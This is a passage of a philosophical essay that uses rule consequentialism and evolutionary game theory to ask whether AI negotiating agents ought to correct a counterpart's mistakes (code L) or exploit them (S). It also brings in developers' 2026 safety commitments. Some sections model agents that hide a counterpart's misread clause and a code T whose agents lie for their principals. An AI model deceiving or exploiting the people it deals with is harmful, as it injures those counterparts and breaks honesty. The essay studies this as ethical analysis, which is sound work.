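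Both companies have therefore said more about outsiders over time. Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles for choosing between possible answers, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It had nothing comparable on how to treat the other side in a negotiation. These changes don't look like drift toward S, but the models had also begun to act for people by then, and an agent that sends messages and signs contracts needs rules that a chatbot doesn't. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ. The agents may also behave differently from what the documents describe, especially given how strongly the models Pham and colleagues tested responded to a persona.

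### Two commitments in 2026

Developers have also openly changed their commitments in response to competitors. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing that pledge so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

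In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised OpenAI would match the commitment. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reported this in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

These safety commitments concern how a company develops its models, not how far an agent may favour its client, so neither episode is a case of L gaining or losing followers. But they resemble moves in the race, since Anthropic's revised pledge makes restraint depend on being ahead and OpenAI's promise copies a rival's cautious move. In the race model, a player who copies a rival's last move can survive where one who always plays safe can't.

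The record is not enough to show that either company was copying a policy because it had succeeded. Altman responded within days, before anyone could know whether embedded evaluators would help or hurt Anthropic's business. He may have agreed with the argument, or expected regulators to ask for the same thing. Anthropic may have feared losing ground, which would be a response to payoffs, but it may also have thought that a pause by one company protects nobody while the others carry on. To detect payoff-driven copying, a researcher would need many dated policy changes by several developers, along with records of how each developer was doing and what the others could see of its results.

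Experiments give some reason to think that firm commitments by some companies can influence others. Han and colleagues cite a study of repeated cooperation games in which players who cooperated whatever the others did helped sustain cooperation among more self-interested people. But in the race, a player who is always safe loses to a rival who starts fast, so the result may not carry over to a contest with a large prize for finishing first.

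Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it lacks the outside enforcer that Binmore thought necessary for agreements that people have reason to break. It will hold only if each company finds it worth keeping, given what the others do.

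## How rule consequentialists score a code that will not last

Rule consequentialists judge a moral code by estimating how well things would go if most people accepted it. Since 2006 they have argued about how many people count as "most". Under each of the main answers, L scores higher than a code that does somewhat less good but keeps its followers. That ranking can reverse once the estimate accounts for followers of L switching to S.

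### Hooker's test

Hooker's test picks the code with the greatest expected value if 90% of each new generation internalizes it. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2008), Hooker and Fletcher apply the 90% to every social and economic group in each society, so the poor have to learn the same basic rules as the rich.

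The score subtracts the burden of teaching a code, which grows as the code becomes more complicated or requires bigger sacrifices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one code is worth 5 more than another once people accept it, but the burden of teaching it is 7 instead of 1, so the simpler code scores 1 higher overall. If two codes tie for first place, Hooker chooses the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unexpected effects, usually bad ones, and a bigger change makes such effects more likely.

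The first payoff table for L and S can show how the test works, though its numbers are only illustrative. The average payoff again stands in for the value of a code. If 90% of companies follow L and the rest follow S, the average payoff is 9.8.

A looser code might let its followers sometimes gain at the other side's expense, though less than followers of S do. Followers of the looser code earn 9.33 from each other. Whatever the mix of the two codes, both groups earn the same, so nobody gains by switching and the looser code keeps its share. If no other rival can beat it either, the average payoff at 90% acceptance stays at 9.2.

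L scores 0.6 higher than the looser code on Hooker's test. L is more demanding, so it may be harder to teach, but that would reverse the ranking only if the added burden of teaching L were greater than 0.6.

### Other levels of acceptance

The philosopher Michael Ridge objected that a 90% acceptance rate is arbitrary, and that a code designed for that rate might work badly at others. For example, a code for a society where 90% of people already accept good rules would forbid trying to convert the rest, because that seems overzealous, but trying to convert others might be a duty where only 60% accept them. Ridge therefore proposed scoring each code by its average expected value over every level of acceptance from 0% to 100%.

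Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code can handle the second society. It already requires people to do good for others and to prevent disasters, up to a limit on how much they must sacrifice over a lifetime. If converting the neighbours would do more good than anything else a person could do, and wouldn't exceed that limit, those rules require it.

They also argue that a single extreme value can determine which code Ridge's averaging favors. Suppose one code is worth 100 at every level of acceptance, while another is worth 323 at 100% acceptance and −10 at the two other levels considered. The second code is chosen because its average is 101, although it is much worse at two of the three levels. This result would be even odder if 100% acceptance were impossible. They add that comparing just three codes at every whole percentage would take more than 300 calculations. They also suspect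 that Ridge's approach would lead to rules that ask people to give more as fewer others help, until the demands became enormous.

In *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, Smith takes the point of view of the generation that teaches a code, which can choose how hard to press it on its children. Harsher methods may win more followers but cause more misery, so beyond some level further acceptance does more harm than good. Each code therefore has a level of acceptance at which it does the most good, and Smith would compare codes at those levels. A generation that looked only at 90% acceptance might choose a code that does well there and miss one that does even better at 75%.

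Tobia's later paper, *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, also lists a theory by Teemu Toppinen that scores every code at 100% acceptance. The next table shows how L and the looser code score under all four approaches if everyone who rejects either code follows S. It leaves out the burden of teaching the codes.

| Where the code is scored | L | Looser code |
|---|---|---|
| At 90% acceptance | 9.8 | 9.2 |
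| On average over all levels | 9.0 | 8.67 |
| At the level where it does best | 10 | 9.33 |
| At 100% acceptance | 10 | 9.33 |

L wins every time because it does more good than the looser code when both have the same share of followers, provided that share is above zero. At zero everyone follows S, and both codes score 8. L therefore wins any test that scores the two codes at the same share, or that averages over shares with the same weights for both. The looser code can win only if L has fewer followers. If the looser code's share is 90%, L scores lower once its own share drops below 60%.

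### What the other 10% do

The table's scores also depend on the assumption that everybody else follows S. To illustrate the problem, Smith uses a code that requires people to repay all their debts. Someone who rejects it might repay their debts except when doing so would leave them destitute, or insist on repaying double, or kill their creditors.

She then shows that the choice can change which code scores higher. Suppose there are two people, one who accepts the code and one who rejects it. A strict code requires an act worth 100. A lax code requires an act worth 90, which is also what self-interest recommends. If the rejecter follows self-interest, the strict code produces 100 + 90, minus 30 for the rejecter's guilt and other people's disapproval, or 160. The lax code produces 90 + 90, minus 5 for guilt, or 175. Nobody disapproves, because nobody can tell that the rejecter isn't following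 the code. But if the rejecter follows the prevailing morality, which recommends an act worth only 10, both codes lose 30 and the strict one scores higher, 80 to 70.

Smith thinks there is no principled way to decide what the rejecters do, and that this defeats every version of rule utilitarianism she considers. The theory of invasion narrows the problem a little. If people copy success, the rejecters who earn the most will become the most common, whatever mix a society begins with. This gives some reason to score L on the assumption that its rejecters follow S, but it is also a reason to doubt that they will remain at 10%.

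Another of her objections concerns rules that tell people to act according to what others do. Three factories stand on a river, which stays healthy if no more than one of them dumps its waste there. The code tells each owner to dump if both or neither of the others do, and to burn the waste if exactly one does. All three owners obey the code if they all dump, which pollutes the river, but they also all obey it if one dumps and the other two burn their waste, which leaves the river healthy. So the value of everyone's accepting this code is indeterminate.

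L could run into the same difficulty. Hooker's own code discourages free riding by not requiring kindness or restraint towards people who refuse to show the same in return. Suppose L had a similar clause, so that its followers held back only with agents that also held back. Two followers would be obeying the code if they both held back and earned 10 each, but also if they exploited each other and earned 8 each. To have a definite score, the code needs a rule about how to begin, such as holding back until the other agent exploits you.

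Even then, scoring the code at a fixed 90% share would count against it. Suppose its followers always recognise followers of S and use S with them, so that each side earns 8. The average payoff across the whole population is then 9.62, compared with 9.8 if followers of L let themselves be exploited, so the code that protects itself does worse on Hooker's test. But its followers earn 9.8 on average while followers of S earn 8, so it gains followers, and the unprotected code loses them. A test that fixes the share counts the lower average payoff but not the gain in followers.

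Hooker's test sets acceptance of a code below 100% so that punishment can have a use. Punishment can deter people who reject the code from doing some of the things it forbids, and the test counts this benefit at 90% acceptance as it would at any other level. In the example, though, followers of S always exploit others when they can, so the only benefit of resisting them is to stop others from joining them.

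### Letting the share change

If followers of L do nothing to protect themselves, their share declines from 90%, as it does in the payoff model. The looser code keeps its average of 9.2. The table below gives L's average over periods of different lengths, measured in the time units of the replicator equation.

| Length of the period | L's average score | L's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.60 | 67% |
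| 1 | 9.29 | 31% |
| 2 | 8.76 | 2% |
| 5 | 8.31 | almost none |

L is the better code only over periods shorter than about 1.13 units. Hooker's formula doesn't set a period, because the length makes no difference to the average if acceptance stays at 90%.

The length of these periods in years depends on how strongly payoffs affect copying. If, as before, each company compares its agent with one other company's every quarter, then 25 years, or roughly one human generation, is about half a unit with an intensity of selection of 0.01 and about five units with an intensity of 0.1.

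Hooker's test restarts teaching with each new generation, which makes a big difference when copying is slow. If every generation starts at 90% and L has lost only a quarter of its followers by the time the next one takes over, L averages 9.60 and remains the better code indefinitely. With the faster copying, L averages 8.31 and the looser code scores much higher. Which code scores higher therefore depends on how fast people copy each other compared with how often teaching begins again.

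A fresh start also needs teachers who accept the code. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker lists a new objection to his theory, that it lacks a plausible account of the first teachers, who can't have already internalized the ideal code. Invasion extends the problem to later generations. When the next generation needs teaching, two thirds of the older one still follow L with the slower copying, but about three people in a million do with the faster copying.

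Starting from a higher share delays L's decline but doesn't prevent it. If 99% of people accept L at first, its share takes about 0.8 units longer to fall to any given level than if 90% do, or about four years at the faster speed. Toppinen's theory scores L at exactly 100% acceptance, which hides the problem entirely because nobody holds another code that people could copy.

The proposal that comes closest to allowing for all this is by Tobia, in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance*. He points out that Ridge's average treats every level of acceptance as equally likely, and that Smith's test can favour a code that does brilliantly at one level but poorly at the levels people will probably reach. He would multiply a code's expected value at each level by the chance of reaching that level if people adopt the code, then add up the results:

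Σ p(lₙ) E[uₙ]

Here p(lₙ) is the probability that n% of people accept the code, and E[uₙ] is the code's expected value at that level. Each code has its own probabilities, so L and the looser code no longer have to be compared at the same level of acceptance. If the probability of a level is the fraction of a period that a code spends there, the formula gives the averages in the table above. Over five units of time, L spends about 70% of the period below 10% acceptance.

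Tobia claims that his test always prefers a code that does better than its rivals at every level. That is true only if all the codes have the same chance of reaching any given level. L does better than the looser code at every level above zero but still loses to it over five units, and a tiny lead at zero wouldn't change that. His formula also has no term for time, so anyone applying it to a declining code must first decide how far ahead to look.

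### Is upkeep already in the score?

Hooker's formula, which Smith quotes in full, says that the calculation "includes all costs of getting the code internalized". A defender of Hooker could say that his test therefore already counts whatever it takes to keep a code going, and that none of this is new. But on its own, the phrase covers only the work of getting people to accept L in the first place. Hooker and Fletcher do write that the costs "recur with each new generation of infants", but the reason they give is that every generation is born about equally selfish, not that a rival code draws away adults who have learned this one.

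But Smith notes that Hooker, elsewhere in his book, also counts the costs of maintaining and reinforcing the code. That wording is broad enough to cover the cost of competing with S. If it does, Hooker's test can count L's instability against it without changing the 90% figure.

The payoff model gives a rough estimate of what it costs to maintain L. At a 90% share, L loses followers equal to 27% of the population per unit of time, and somebody would have to win back that many to keep the share steady. L's lead over the looser code is 0.6, so L remains the better code if winning back each company costs less than about 2.2, roughly a fifth of what a company earns in one unit of time. Upkeep costs much less while S is still rare. At a 99% share, only about 3% of the population leaves L per unit of time, and L would remain the better code even if each return cost up to 26.

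The charge assumes that someone will do the work of keeping L at 90%. In the payoff model, a company gains 3 per deal by switching to S, and nobody has an incentive to pay it to switch back. If L can't stay at 90% however much is spent, its score of 9.8 describes a state that lasts only a moment. Hooker and Fletcher, criticising Ridge, thought it strange to follow a code because of how well it would do at a level of acceptance that can't occur. The same complaint applies to scoring a code at 90% when it can't stay there.

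Another part of Hooker's theory might seem to exclude these costs, because he leaves out the cost of undoing moral beliefs people already hold. In his example, adults raised to believe that members of one religion deserve the best jobs would find it much harder to learn religious equality than children who had never learned otherwise, and he doesn't think this difficulty should count against equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that counting such costs would lead to different ideal codes for 1960s Michigan and 1960s Mississippi, because people in one place had more racism to unlearn.

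The effort of winning companies back from S counts against L, even if it involves correcting mistaken beliefs. Hooker leaves the correction of old mistakes out of the calculation because they exist whichever code a society considers next, and so shouldn't skew the comparison. But S gains followers here because of the conduct L requires. S's followers earn 13 only because L's followers are vulnerable to them, and they gain no such lead over followers of the looser code.

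### People who never accepted the code and people who left it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why teaching a moral code never succeeds with everyone. Some people learn rules that differ from the ones they were taught, and some of them are badly mistaken about right and wrong. Others learn the rules but don't care enough to keep them, and a few have no moral motivation at all. Better teaching might reduce the number of such people, but their income has little to do with it.

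Companies that switch to S have a different reason. They may have understood L and followed it well for years, then noticed that followers of S were doing better. Punishing a few incurable offenders won't stop such companies from switching, but making S unprofitable would. A survey taken when 10% of the population reject L might not distinguish these companies from the incurable offenders. If nobody wanted to copy any of the 10%, L would stay at 90% and its score of 9.8 would remain correct.

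Hooker could reply that people who have internalized a code don't drop it easily. As Smith explains the term, they are disposed to keep the code and to encourage others to keep it. They feel guilty when they break it, resent others who do, and believe these reactions are justified. Such people might go on following L at a loss for a long time. If 90% of a generation were like this, the payoff model would overstate how fast they abandon it.

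This is a good reply when the people who follow a code also decide whether to keep it, but with AI agents those are separate roles. An agent could hold to L as firmly as any human, and the company that uses it could still replace it with one that follows S. L would then lose market share even though no agent had abandoned it. For the reply to work, the companies would have to internalize L too, at least enough to keep an agent that costs them money.

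Some recent versions of rule consequentialism avoid choosing a level of acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they select the code that would be best to teach to everyone, given that some people will learn it badly or not at all. The share of people who accept a code can therefore vary with the code. The encyclopedia discusses only failures of teaching, but the formula does not rule out counting people who learn L well and give it up ten years later because S benefits them more. A score that included them would again depend on how fast they left and how far into the future it extended.

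## Should a moral code have to be stable as well as optimal?

Rule consequentialists could consider only codes that survive competition and pick the one that does the most good. They would then not need to estimate how fast people will leave a code. Where S can invade L, they would exclude L without working out how much good it does.

There are four views one could take of this idea, and they lead to different conclusions about L.

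| View of stability | What follows for L |
|---|---|
| A code must be stable to be right | L is not the right code if S can invade it, however much good it would do |
| Instability is one cost among others | L is right if it does enough good before it declines |
| Stability belongs to a code and its enforcement together | L is right if a court or similar body can keep it going at a reasonable cost |
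| Stability has no bearing on what is right | L is right even if nobody keeps it |

### What the requirement would be

A defender of the stability requirement would do better to hold that the right code is the best of the stable codes. The simplest version requires the right code to be both the best of all codes and stable. If the best code is unstable, no code meets both conditions, and so no act is wrong.

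Evolutionary stability is too strict a test even for that. S invades L, so L fails. S and the looser code from the previous section, whose followers earn 9.33 from each other, earn the same as each other at every mix, so neither is evolutionarily stable against the other. All three codes therefore fail the test, even though again nothing is wrong.

A milder test would require only that no rival earn more than the established code. The looser code and S both pass, and the looser code is better. But because the test allows ties, S could still become common by drift.

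### The case for requiring stability

The most direct argument for requiring stability comes from Binmore's assumption that people cheat whenever they can. If he is right, a society can't choose a code that people gain by leaving. As evidence, he points out that nearly all subjects in laboratory experiments defect after playing the prisoner's dilemma for money about ten times.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus disputes this picture of people. He argues that internalized moral rules are fundamental to cooperation even in very small groups, and that there is impressive evidence that people follow such rules even when doing so goes strongly against their own interests.

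Experiments on public goods give each of them some support. Moen's *Making Sense of Full Compliance* (2022) describes a typical version. Ten players each have a dollar and decide how much to put in a common pot, and then every player receives half the total. If all ten give their dollar, each gets $5. If one keeps the dollar while the others give theirs, that player ends up with $5.50 and the rest with $4.50. Over several rounds, contributions typically start at about 50 cents and fall almost to nothing. When players can pay to punish each other, contributions rise towards the full dollar, although punishing never benefits the punisher materially.

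Cooperation decays if people gain by cheating, as Binmore expects, but many people will make sacrifices to uphold a rule, as Gaus expects. This helps L only if the companies that choose the agents will do the same.

John Rawls made a related demand of theories of justice. Moen reports that Rawls called a conception of justice "seriously defective" unless real people could bring themselves to comply voluntarily. Its principles must not require citizens to abandon their fundamental interests, because people who feel alienated from their society lose the motivation to comply. If the principles prove too demanding, the people who chose them in the original position should get more information and choose again. Rawls wanted a conception of justice to generate its own support, so that people who live under it want to do their part as long as others do theirs.

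Rawls's test of stability differs from resistance to invasion because it concerns what people will want once they are confident that others comply. It fits the version of the payoff model in which distrust limits S's payoff to 9, where a company that expects others to follow L does best by following it too. In the first payoff table, a company gains 3 by switching to S however confident it is about the others, so only a sense of justice could keep it following L. S passes the evolutionary test against L but does badly on Rawls's, because everyone living under universal S would be better off under L and so has no reason to be glad of S.

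A third argument is that an unstable code can leave the people who keep it worse off than if it had never existed. In the first payoff table, followers of L earn 9.5 when 90% of companies follow it, 7.5 when half do and 5.5 when 10% do. Everyone would earn 8 if nobody had ever followed L, so its followers are worse off once its share falls below 60%. L then no longer fits Rawls's description of society as a "cooperative venture for mutual advantage".

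This doesn't show that L's limits are wrong, because L could let its followers defend themselves. In the version from the previous section that uses S against followers of S, L's followers never earn less than 8. The argument against L's limits is stronger where nobody can tell who follows which code.

### Has anyone defended the requirement?

Nobody appears to have argued in print that the right code is the best of those that can resist invasion. The literature is large and may contain such an argument, but the best-known authors who come close to this position hold a different view.

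Binmore, who is not a rule consequentialist, puts stability first in his account of how norms evolve and which reforms can work. Rawls chose his principles for their fairness and rejected the idea that justice consists in producing the most good. Moen quotes the philosopher David Schmidtz, who holds that choosing a principle means choosing a compliance problem, and that we should pick one we can live with. A rule consequentialist could accept that by counting the compliance problem against the principle.

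Philosophers who apply evolutionary game theory to ethics have mostly used it to explain morality. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (2026) says they aim to show how justice and morality could emerge as beneficial products of social learning and mimicry. Such an explanation leaves open whether a code that would not have emerged can still be right.

The closest attempt is a preliminary draft, *Morality*, in which Studtmann, Gouri Suresh and Wiedenbeck (2024) compared 31 moral outlooks by simulation. For each pairing of outlooks, two agents played 100,000 randomly generated games with two options each. Some outlooks are mixtures, in which the agent chooses both an action and the principle by which to judge it. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann describe this model of moral choice in a separate paper.

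The draft distinguishes the outlook that does best when everybody shares it from the one that competes best against selfish agents. "Kantian" here means judging an action by what would happen if both sides took it. The highest possible average payoff is about 45.8.

| Outlook | Payoff if everyone shares it | Share it keeps in a mix with selfish agents | Average payoff in that mix |
|---|---|---|---|
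| Utilitarian and Kantian | 43.3 | 37% | 35.9 |
| Selfish and Kantian | 39.4 | 60% | 37.4 |
| Selfish only | 27.8 | does not apply | 27.8 |

Studtmann and colleagues call an outlook viable if it can keep a place among selfish agents when meetings are random. Eight of the 31 outlooks are viable, and all eight have a Kantian component. If a moral rule must survive competition with selfishness, they write, the selfish and Kantian mixture is the strongest contender. They don't claim that a moral rule must meet this condition, and they say that deciding which outlook is correct takes metaethical argument beyond the scope of their paper.

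Viability is also weaker than stability. A selfish agent earns 43.9 against members of the selfish and Kantian mixture, who earn 39.4 against each other, so selfish agents can invade. None of the eight viable outlooks would be evolutionarily stable.

Someone can also prefer the outlook that survives best without requiring a moral code to be stable. At the shares the two mixtures can keep, the selfish and Kantian mixture gives everybody 37.4, and the utilitarian and Kantian mixture gives everybody 35.9. A rule consequentialist who scored them at those shares would choose the selfish and Kantian mixture for its consequences alone.

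### Vile codes and ruthless rivals

A stable moral code can still be vile. Suppose agents offer bad terms to customers from some minority and shun any agent that treats those customers fairly. If being shunned would lose an agent more than fair dealing would gain it, no agent gains by stopping alone. Stability also doesn't single out impartial motives. Avataneo and colleagues found that loyalty and authority can be evolutionarily stable, as can care and fairness.

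A defender can reply that a code must be both stable and optimal. Agents could just as well shun those who discriminate, and that code would be equally stable and do more good, so it would be preferable.

This reply works only if some decent code is stable, and a ruthless rival can ensure that none is. Suppose followers of S keep quiet about other people's mistakes but don't lie. Someone then devises a code, T, that also allows lies. In each deal, a follower of T gains an extra 4 for its own principal and leaves the other side 8 worse off. It earns 9 against a follower of S, while followers of S earn 8 from each other, so T invades. Once everyone follows T, they all earn 6, and a lone follower of S would earn 5.

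If L, S and T are the only codes available, the requirement selected S before anyone thought of T and selects T afterwards. Lying to a counterpart therefore goes from wrong to permissible, which means the least scrupulous competitor determines what is wrong.

Rule consequentialists already resist this kind of influence when they refuse to mark down a better code because old prejudices are hard to unlearn. The main reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that doing so would give weight to moral ideas that rule consequentialism itself can't justify. A stability requirement would let S and T rule out a code.

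Rule consequentialists do let wrongdoers affect the rules in other ways. The best code contains rules about punishment because some people will break its other rules, and towns need locks because of burglars. But burglars affect only how much a town should spend on locks, not whether burglary is permissible.

The defender's better reply is that L can change the payoffs. A court might make followers of S and T pay for the losses they cause, or developers might let others inspect their agents and refuse to deal with the dishonest ones. The best stable code might then be close to L. This is a good reply where such defences exist, but elsewhere the requirement still permits whatever the most ruthless code permits.

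In *The Order of Public Reason*, Gaus first asks which rules everyone has sufficient reason to accept, then leaves social evolution to settle on one of them. This reverses Binmore's order, which puts stability first and fairness last. In the payoff example, everybody is better off under L or the looser code than under S, so both might count as acceptable while S does not. If companies then settled on the looser code because it keeps its followers, their choice would be legitimate even though L does more good. But nothing confines evolution to the acceptable codes, so S could still drive out L.

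### Stable against what?

A code's stability depends on its circumstances. In the earlier examples, L's stability depended on which rivals it faced, who met whom and what companies counted as success. Under the strict requirement, a seller's agent that kept quiet about a misread clause might act wrongly in one market but not in another, only because companies in the two markets choose their partners differently.

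Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, similarly argues that evolutionary explanations have to be comparative, because one trait can beat a second and lose to a third. Evolution might favour people who look after themselves over people who try to benefit everyone equally, but it would favour people who make sacrifices for their descendants over both.

He adds that moral ideas can spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. An emperor may impose a religion, or an idea may become popular because people associate it with someone charismatic. If the spread of an idea doesn't show that it is true, its disappearance doesn't show that it is false.

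A defender could accept that right and wrong vary with the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some rule consequentialists argue for letting the code differ between societies. Rules about water, for example, reasonably differ between a desert and a rainforest. But in practice, a company could not tell whether it had done wrong without knowing how companies choose partners, what they copy and which codes its competitors might invent. It could not teach all that to its staff as a moral rule.

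If the right code had to be stable against each new rival, it would also keep changing. Moen raises a similar problem for Rawls, who was willing to revise his principles if people wouldn't comply with them. People find ways around rules, regulators rewrite the rules, and people find new ways around those. Danièle Nouy, who chaired the European Central Bank's supervisory board, worried about banks' ability to do this repeatedly. Moen concludes that an ideal that theorists must keep adjusting to the latest evasion can't serve as a long-term target. The same applies to a code that must be revised for each new rival.

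### Decline as a cost

On one view, instability is a drawback to be weighed with others, so rule consequentialists don't need a separate stability requirement. Their theory judges codes only by their consequences, so a code's decline matters because people lose the good it was doing. A theorist who subtracts that loss from the code's score and then disqualifies the code for being unstable counts the same loss twice.

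A stability requirement could also do harm. In the previous section, L averaged 9.60 against the looser code's 9.2 when copying was slow and teaching began again with each generation. The requirement would still rule out L, losing 0.4 per company in every deal. With the faster copying, the looser code scores higher, so anyone who counts decline against a code will reject L even without the requirement.

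A defender of the stability requirement might argue that nobody can estimate the speed of copying accurately enough to rely on it, since the earlier estimates ran from about a year to more than 70 years. It is easier to check whether S earns more than L than to predict how quickly S will win. This is a reasonable argument for using stability as a rule of thumb, but not for rejecting a code that we know will decline slowly.

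The two views also converge as the period gets longer. If nobody teaches L again, its early good makes up an ever smaller part of the average, and in the end only what lasts counts. So the disagreement is about temporary good. Someone who thinks fifty years of fair dealing are worth having, even if they end, has no reason to accept the requirement that a code be stable.

Treating instability as a drawback is awkward too, because it makes the wrongness of the seller's silence depend on how fast companies copy each other, which seems to have little to do with the buyer the silence harmed. S still influences the choice of code, but only through the harm it actually does. Other benefits can outweigh that harm, and anyone who slows the spread of S reduces it.

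### Codes together with their enforcement

Perhaps we can't judge whether L is stable without asking who enforces it. A court that penalized followers of S by more than their gain of 3 would protect L, and a rule consequentialist could assess L and the court together.

Almost any code becomes stable with enough enforcement, including the vile one that shuns anybody who treats a minority fairly. So stability can't distinguish good packages from bad ones. That depends on how much good the code does and how much the enforcement costs. Universal L gives each company 0.67 more per deal than the universal looser code, which needs no court, so the package is better only if enforcement costs less than 0.67 per company per deal. The view about enforcement thus becomes a version of the view about costs.

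Those costs are hard to predict, because penalties sometimes backfire. Moen gives the example of Boston's fire commissioner, who was tired of firefighters calling in sick on Mondays and Fridays. In December 2001 he ended unlimited paid sick leave and allowed 15 days a year. That Christmas Day and New Year's Eve, ten times as many firefighters called in sick as the year before. He cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the following year their sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. The economist Samuel Bowles thinks the firefighters felt disrespected and lost their earlier motivation.

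Other research that Moen cites suggests that penalties or rewards can weaken moral motivation and still produce the desired conduct if they are large enough. In the payoff model, a penalty of 1 leaves S ahead of L by 2. If companies that had kept L out of conscience decided that following S was worth the penalty, L would lose followers faster than with no penalty. A penalty of 4 would make S unprofitable whatever the companies' motives. But it would deter only misconduct that somebody detects, and nobody detected the seller's silence.

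The effect of punishment also seems to depend on the values of the people punished. Gaus reports experiments in which one player could take money from another, who could then retaliate. Players who thought their own taking had been unfair took less the next time, while those who saw nothing unfair about it took as much as before. A company that regards S as ordinary business may likewise treat sanctions as bad luck.

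He also describes an experiment by Simon Knight on offers to split a sum of money. People's decisions to accept or reject an offer depended more on how the proposer had treated them than on whether the proposer was generally fair. This counts against the idea that companies will shun agents with a bad record. If companies respond as Knight's subjects did, many will go on dealing with an agent that follows S as long as it treats them well.

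Small societies do suppress cheats, but sometimes by doing terrible harm. Gaus cites a database in which about half of the hunter-gatherer societies had practised capital punishment, and thinks the true share may be much higher. The people who keep such a code bear the harm of keeping it stable, and a rule consequentialist has to count that harm when evaluating the code.

Rules need less enforcement when people have internalized them. Gaus notes that even where cooperation is already in everyone's interest, a moral rule can help sustain it despite mistakes and uncertainty. L therefore works best with both enforcement and conscience. Gaus also notes that models of internalization often end with a population divided between opportunists and people who have internalized the rules, so L will probably always need some enforcement.

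### Right even if nobody keeps it

Moen quotes the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that if people could live up to a standard but won't, this is "a defect of people, not of the theory". On this view, the companies that abandon L have simply done wrong.

Moen's defence of Rawls gives a more specific reason to look beyond what people will do. Critics say that Rawls dodges the question of how to make people comply by assuming that everyone does. Moen replies that the assumption serves to identify each person's fair share, which is what they must contribute if everyone does their part. When others stop contributing, fairness doesn't require anyone to do more than this share, though people may do more out of generosity.

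Rule consequentialists can't use this defence as it stands. Rawls uses full compliance to define what each person owes, whereas Hooker uses 90% acceptance to estimate how much good a code does, and an estimate based on a false assumption may be wrong. But the idea of a fair share does help to judge what L requires of a company whose rivals have stopped following it. L requires the company to give up 3 per deal whether everyone or hardly anyone follows it. When its rivals stop, the company gets less in return, because it's no longer protected from the loss of 5 that S causes. Moen holds that institutions can't require people to contribute to a scheme that doesn't benefit them as well as others. That counts against a law that imposes L without stopping S.

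He also warns against using a model of fairness to guide practice directly. Trying to enforce it could make everybody worse off, as in Boston, or even make society less fair. He thinks we can still use the model to limit what institutions ask of people and to criticise those who don't do their share. We could use L in the same way, criticising the seller's agent and the company that chose it without concluding that a government should require every agent to follow L.

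Hooker argues that if nobody should be blamed for following the best public rules, there are strong reasons to accept that those rules determine what is wrong. A code can't serve for long as a public standard of blame if people keep abandoning it, so on a view like his, stability seems to matter at least somewhat. But an unstable code could still serve as that standard for a generation.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

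Another argument for the stability requirement is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If L can't stay in general use, it might seem that nobody can have a duty to follow it.

But the duty falls on each developer, while the supposed impossibility concerns all of them together. A single developer can build agents that point out a counterpart's mistake. Suppose one with 30% of the market keeps to L while all its rivals use S. Its users average 6.5 per deal instead of the 8 they would get if it switched. Its rivals' users average 9.5 instead of 8, and because there are more of them, the market average is 8.6 instead of 8. So the developer can follow L and does some good by following it, though its own users lose and only its rivals' users gain.

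Even the claim about all developers together is doubtful. When S invades L in the model, every company has a reason to leave L, but each could stay, and if they all did, L would last.

The argument is more convincing when a developer's survival is at stake. A developer that loses customers every year may go bankrupt, and then it can't supply agents that follow any code. Competition can therefore remove the followers of L even if none of them changes its mind. But the developer can keep to L until it goes bankrupt. That may be too much to ask of anyone. If so, the objection is that L is too demanding, and rule consequentialists already take into account how demanding a rule is.

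L also doesn't have to require so much. Moen points out that Kant thought an ideal community, where nobody treats anyone merely as a means, was achievable only in peace, but didn't expect nations to leave themselves open to attack in the meantime. Kant proposed laws of war that kept lasting peace as the goal. L could have similar rules for a market in which S is common. An agent might withhold information from a counterpart known to exploit people, or refuse to deal with it, but still correct a mistake by a counterpart that has exploited no one.
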